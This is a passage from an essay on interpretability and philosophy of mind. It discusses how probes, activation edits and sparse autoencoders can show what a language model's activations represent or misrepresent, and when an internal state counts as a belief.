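Harding gives the example of a BERT model fine-tuned to judge grammaticality. It classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has mistaken the noun "waltzes" for a verb. To test this, the researcher edits the model's activations so that the predictions of every plausible probe for part of speech move closer to the truth. Harding calls this a *correct* intervention. The edit in Harding's test for use makes the probes less certain instead, but both edits should leave other properties alone. Harding measures closeness to the truth by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here equals the probe's loss because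 "waltzes" is certainly a noun. If a probe gives "noun" a probability of 0.1 before the edit and 0.8 after it, the divergence falls from 3.32 bits to 0.32.

The activation misrepresented "waltzes" if the edit improves the output as expected, here by raising the probability BERT gives to "grammatical". If the output doesn't change, the mistake may lie in another activation, or the explanation may be wrong. BERT's output depends only on the final activation at the first token, so the researcher has to edit the activation for "waltzes" in a layer early enough for attention to carry the change to that token.

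The edit might also push BERT towards classifying any sentence as grammatical. Making the same edit in "John danced waltzes across room the" would test this, since BERT should still classify that sentence as ungrammatical.

The test for misrepresentation also assumes a choice of concept. Suppose an edit makes the probe classify "news" as singular, and the network then writes "is". If the activation represents number, the edit corrected it, but if it represents "plural or ends in s", the edit replaced a true value with a false one, and the output improved because two mistakes cancelled. We can explain the network's original failure as a misrepresentation only if we use the label "plural". This is a reason to prefer that label, but mainly for someone who already wants to explain success and failure at agreement.

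Yetman leaves the possibility of error out of the definition of representation, partly because misrepresentation doesn't always cause failure. A driver whose map is right only about the highways will do well by staying on them. Chalmers suggests that the possibility of error is a requirement that any good theory of content must meet, more than a principle that determines content. That seems right, because knowing that an activation can be wrong doesn't tell us what it is about, but a theory on which it could never be wrong must be incomplete.

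Philosophers also disagree about which failures count as misrepresentation. An activation may be wrong because the earlier layers processed an ordinary input badly, or because the inputs or the world have changed since training, as when a country moves its capital. Harding notes that some defenders of function-based theories, including Neander, would usually deny that the second kind of failure is misrepresentation, since the system is working as it should in a changed environment.

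### A probe's mistake need not be the network's

A probe only stands in for the later layers, so it can go wrong when the network doesn't. For a sentence whose subject is "news", there are four possible results:

| Probe | Verb | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| singular | is | neither has made a mistake |
| plural | are | the activation misrepresents the subject's number |
| plural | is | the probe has misread the activation, or the network has corrected the mistake later |
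| singular | are | the later layers have made the mistake, or they don't use what the probe reads |

These explanations are provisional until the researcher has tested them by editing the activation. Harding requires every plausible probe to agree, which reduces the risk of mistaking one probe's quirks for properties of the network. In practice, a researcher would train several probes and treat them as a sample of the plausible ones.

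If a network sometimes misrepresents Z, a more accurate probe may be a worse guide to what the network represents. Suppose the network misrepresents number in 6 sentences out of 100. A probe that reads the network's encoding perfectly will score 94% against the true labels. A probe that scores 99% must be right about at least five of the sentences the network misrepresents, so it must be using information that the network didn't act on. Training encourages this because it fits the probe to the true labels rather than to the network's encoding. Researchers should therefore also compare the probe's answers with the network's behaviour on inputs where the network fails.

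### From concepts to propositions and beliefs

A concept such as "cat" is neither true nor false on its own, unlike the claim "there is a cat on the mat". So an activation can be wrong only if it represents something as true, even something as simple as "this sentence has a plural subject". Chalmers argues that interpretability research should therefore look for *propositions* as well as concepts. For example, a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active might represent "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

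Some probes already work at the level of whole statements. Chalmers describes one that determines whether a statement such as "the key is in the chest" is true in a small fictional world. Building a separate probe for each statement would be impractical when there are many, so Feng and colleagues (2024) combined three probes. One identifies names, another countries, and the third which name goes with which country. Together they can identify statements such as "Greg lives in Italy".

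We also need to know the *attitude* a system takes to a proposition. It might believe that a war has started, want one to start, or suppose that one has started to work out what would follow. If there is no war, only the belief is mistaken. A model writing a story about a war may represent one without error. Probing is better suited to beliefs than to goals, because researchers can label statements as true or false but have no independent record of a model's goals.

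Chalmers's long-term aim is *thought logging*, which means keeping a running record of a system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, the record might include the goal of winning and a probability of 0.8 that a certain move will win. Some philosophers doubt that machines have beliefs or desires at all, so Chalmers allows for "generalized" attitudes that don't require a mind. Even a thermostat can have these attitudes, such as representing the temperature as 60 degrees and aiming for 70.

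Content may also depend on things outside the network. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where a different substance, XYZ, looks and behaves just like water. People there who say "water" mean XYZ, even if they are exactly like us inside. If this applies to AI systems, we could not determine the full content of an activation from the network alone. Chalmers suggests that for many purposes a description such as "the clear liquid around here" would be enough.

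Herrmann and Levinstein, whose tests of truth probes appeared earlier, proposed four conditions for treating an internal state of a language model as a belief:

- **Accuracy.** The state mostly marks true statements as true and false ones as false.
- **Coherence.** Its verdicts fit together, so it doesn't mark both a statement and its negation as true.
- **Uniformity.** It works in the same way across different subjects.
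- **Use.** The model tends to use it as we would expect a belief to be used when it determines its output.

An accurate truth probe can fail the other three conditions. For example, the early-layer probe on Llama-3.1-8B was incoherent because it did not account for the effect of "not". Yetman thinks the four conditions define one particular kind of representation. They concern truth, but most of what a network represents, such as whether a subject is singular or plural, need not be a belief. Yetman also finds the condition on use too vague, and would require the state to play a causal role in the mechanisms that produce robust behaviour.

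The accuracy requirement allows some beliefs to be false, but not most. This is reasonable for a general truth direction, since a state that was usually wrong would be a poor candidate for one. It is less suitable for a single subject on which the training text was consistently mistaken.

### Concepts without human names

The candidates so far have been labels that people already use, but a network's activations may match none of them. Harding expects some of the properties that matter for a network to be "alien", with no obvious connection to existing concepts. The frog's case may be similar, since "fly", "food" and "small, dark, moving thing" are our concepts and the frog may not distinguish between them.

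The same doubt applies to attitudes. Patricia and Paul Churchland have long argued that "belief" and "desire" are crude terms from everyday psychology. Chalmers accepts that researchers may need to replace them with more precise categories for AI systems, but thinks it would be hard to explain those systems without something like goals and models of the world.

Researchers can look for a network's concepts without choosing labels first. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few components from a very large set. Chalmers describes one for Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, that had 34 million components, with only about 100 active at a time. Just under half seemed interpretable, although Claude itself did the interpreting. Human labels clearly didn't fit every component, but that doesn't show that the others were alien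 concepts, because some may be products of the method.

Even the components with good labels raise the disjunction problem. One component responded especially to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, but some other bridges could activate it too. Based on what activates it, we might label it "Golden Gate Bridge or certain other bridges". But when researchers amplified it, Claude kept talking about the Golden Gate Bridge in particular, which favours the narrower label. A single word may not describe both what activates a component and what it does.
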